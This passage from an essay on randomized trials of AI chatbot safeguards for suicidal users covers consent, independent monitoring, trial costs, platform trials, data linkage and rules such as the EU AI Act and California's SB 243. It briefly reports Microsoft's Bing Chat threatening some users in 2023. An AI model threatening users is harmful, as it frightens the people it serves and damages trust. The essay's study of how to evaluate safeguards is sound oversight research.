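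Vogt and colleagues found the least aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because people could see that nobody yet knew what worked. A company might therefore get a better reception if it admits that it doesn't know whether its safeguard works. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that famous scandals over online experiments involved policies that were objectionable in themselves, such as a dating site lying to customers about how well they matched. A company should therefore test only versions it could defend giving to everyone.

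Governments face similar pressure. *Strengthening research preparedness for crises* reports that Norwegian agencies found it easier to give everyone a programme with uncertain effects than to introduce it gradually so that researchers could study it. Giving it to everyone at once exposes more people to any harm it does and makes that harm harder to detect.

### Consent and monitoring

*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. In the United States, federal rules on human research mainly cover studies that the government funds or regulates, so a company testing its own product may not need outside approval. Consent and outside approval matter much more in a trial among suicidal people than in a test of two button colours.

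Ethics boards usually waive consent for low-risk trials when seeking it would make the trial impracticable, according to Vogt and colleagues. OpenAI could argue that both versions of its model were fit for release, that a consent form could distress someone in crisis, and that people who agreed might differ from those who refused. A board might reply that a trial counting suicide attempts isn't low-risk.

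A company could reasonably compromise by telling all users in advance that it runs safety trials, letting them opt out, and explaining the trial to participants afterwards. Some people would still object. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* reports that about half of Americans surveyed disagreed with emergency research without consent, although more than half said they would take part themselves.

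People who don't know they are in a trial can't leave when it goes badly, so independent monitoring matters more than usual. The monitoring board needs up-to-date data on harm and the power to stop the trial without the company's permission. Under Freedman's standard, a trial should stop once no open-minded expert who had seen the results would still favour the losing version, so a weak early trend is not enough.

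### Whether trials are too slow

Four leading models launched while Active Site's laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. One of the researchers who ran it says cost isn't the main obstacle, since two well-known biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. People who can organise such trials are harder to find.

The cost was still about $12,400 per participant. At that price, a trial with the 1,340 people needed to test a filter that halves the completion rate would cost nearly $17 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because much of the expense is fixed.

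Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the same researcher proposes that developers run benchmarks for every release, with larger trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do with a model. This plan assumes a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It can do that with a model on its own servers, but not with one that people have already downloaded.

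Some developers of automated medical tests think even this is too slow. They say a model may change four times during a single trial, so only continuous automated testing can keep up. *AI's Rapid Rise in Medicine Sparks a Call for Guardrails* (Handler, 2025) reports similar concerns from a meeting of more than sixty experts, who noted that a hospital's sepsis alert can change weekly.

Automated tests can keep up with changes in a model's outputs, but running them daily doesn't make them better at predicting what happens to people. Occasional trials could show how far to trust the daily scores.

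Trials in a large live product can also be much faster than Active Site's. Detecting a difference in help-seeking as large as Koko's takes about 1,200 people per group. A ChatGPT trial could recruit both groups in a week by enrolling fewer than 1% of the users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 30 days of follow-up, it could finish within the 49 days that the August version was the default. A trial that followed self-harm for 90 days would have to keep both versions running for its participants after the next release.

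### Trials that never end

Handler reports that the experts called for "platform" trials, which stay open while treatments enter and leave. A company would keep one control group running and add a new group for each new safeguard. Testing four safeguards in separate trials with 1,000 people per group takes 8,000 people, but with a shared control group it takes 5,000. But if the control group does unusually badly by chance, all four safeguards will look better than they are.

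Once another version has proved better than the control, equipoise ends and that version should become the new control, as in this invented schedule.

| Months | Control group | Versions on trial |
|---|---|---|
| January and February | A | B |
| March and April | A | B and C |
| May and June | B | C and D |

Researchers should compare C's first users with people who joined the control group in March and April, not in January. Otherwise, a change in the users or the news could look like an effect of C.

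Nobody compares D with A directly, but researchers can add the two steps:

effect of D against A = (effect of D against B) + (effect of B against A)

If B prevents three more harms per 1,000 users than A, and D prevents two more than B, then D prevents five more than A. This assumes that B's advantage over A in the spring would still hold in the summer. The uncertainty also grows with each step. If each estimate has a standard error of 1, their sum has a standard error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. After many replacements, the company may know that each version improved on the last but have only an imprecise estimate of the total improvement.

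### Who holds the data

AI companies know which version each user had and what was said, but hospitals and death registries hold the records of who came to harm. Hardly anyone can link the two, and outsiders can't check what companies choose not to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

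Handler quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, as saying that no American health system can currently validate an algorithm once it is in use. The experts at the meeting proposed a shared network modelled on Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drug safety. Each organisation would keep its own records, run the same analysis and share only the results. For chatbots, the network would also need a secure way to match accounts with medical records.

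### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check that it still complies with the Act. An ordinary chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce serious risks. These rules could produce useful data, but they don't require anyone to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents.

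California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, is closer to the October update. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but not evidence that the referrals help. A rising count could mean that the detector improved, that more users were in distress, or that the chatbot referred people who didn't need it.

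The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures without knowing whether those procedures protect anyone. None of these steps measures the effect of safeguards, though the standards could still require such a measurement.

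Even in medicine, the FDA can clear an AI device without proof that it improves patients' health, according to the experts' report that Handler describes.

### Whether policy should wait for evidence

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Strict rules based on a wrong guess can be costly and may not make anyone safer. The reversals in medicine support this caution.

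Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard of evidence favours whoever benefits from the lack of it. Companies control much of the data, some harms are hard to measure, and harms that haven't happened yet leave no record. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. At 95% confidence, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 28%. Casper and colleagues also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, and note that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article didn't list. Readers should know about those ties, but the ties don't make the researchers' argument wrong.

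The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, say that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed up research. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that make risks easier to study, and list 15 goals for such rules.

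People still disagree about what to do before the evidence arrives, and the answer should depend on the harm. For an AI-assisted biological attack, waiting for a trial means never acting, because no trial could measure the effect. For common harms, a large company could often get an answer within months. A government that requires a new safeguard for suicidal users could also require large companies to introduce it in random order over a few months and publish the results. Users would get the safeguard before there was proof that it worked, and the government could drop the requirement if the safeguard proved harmful.
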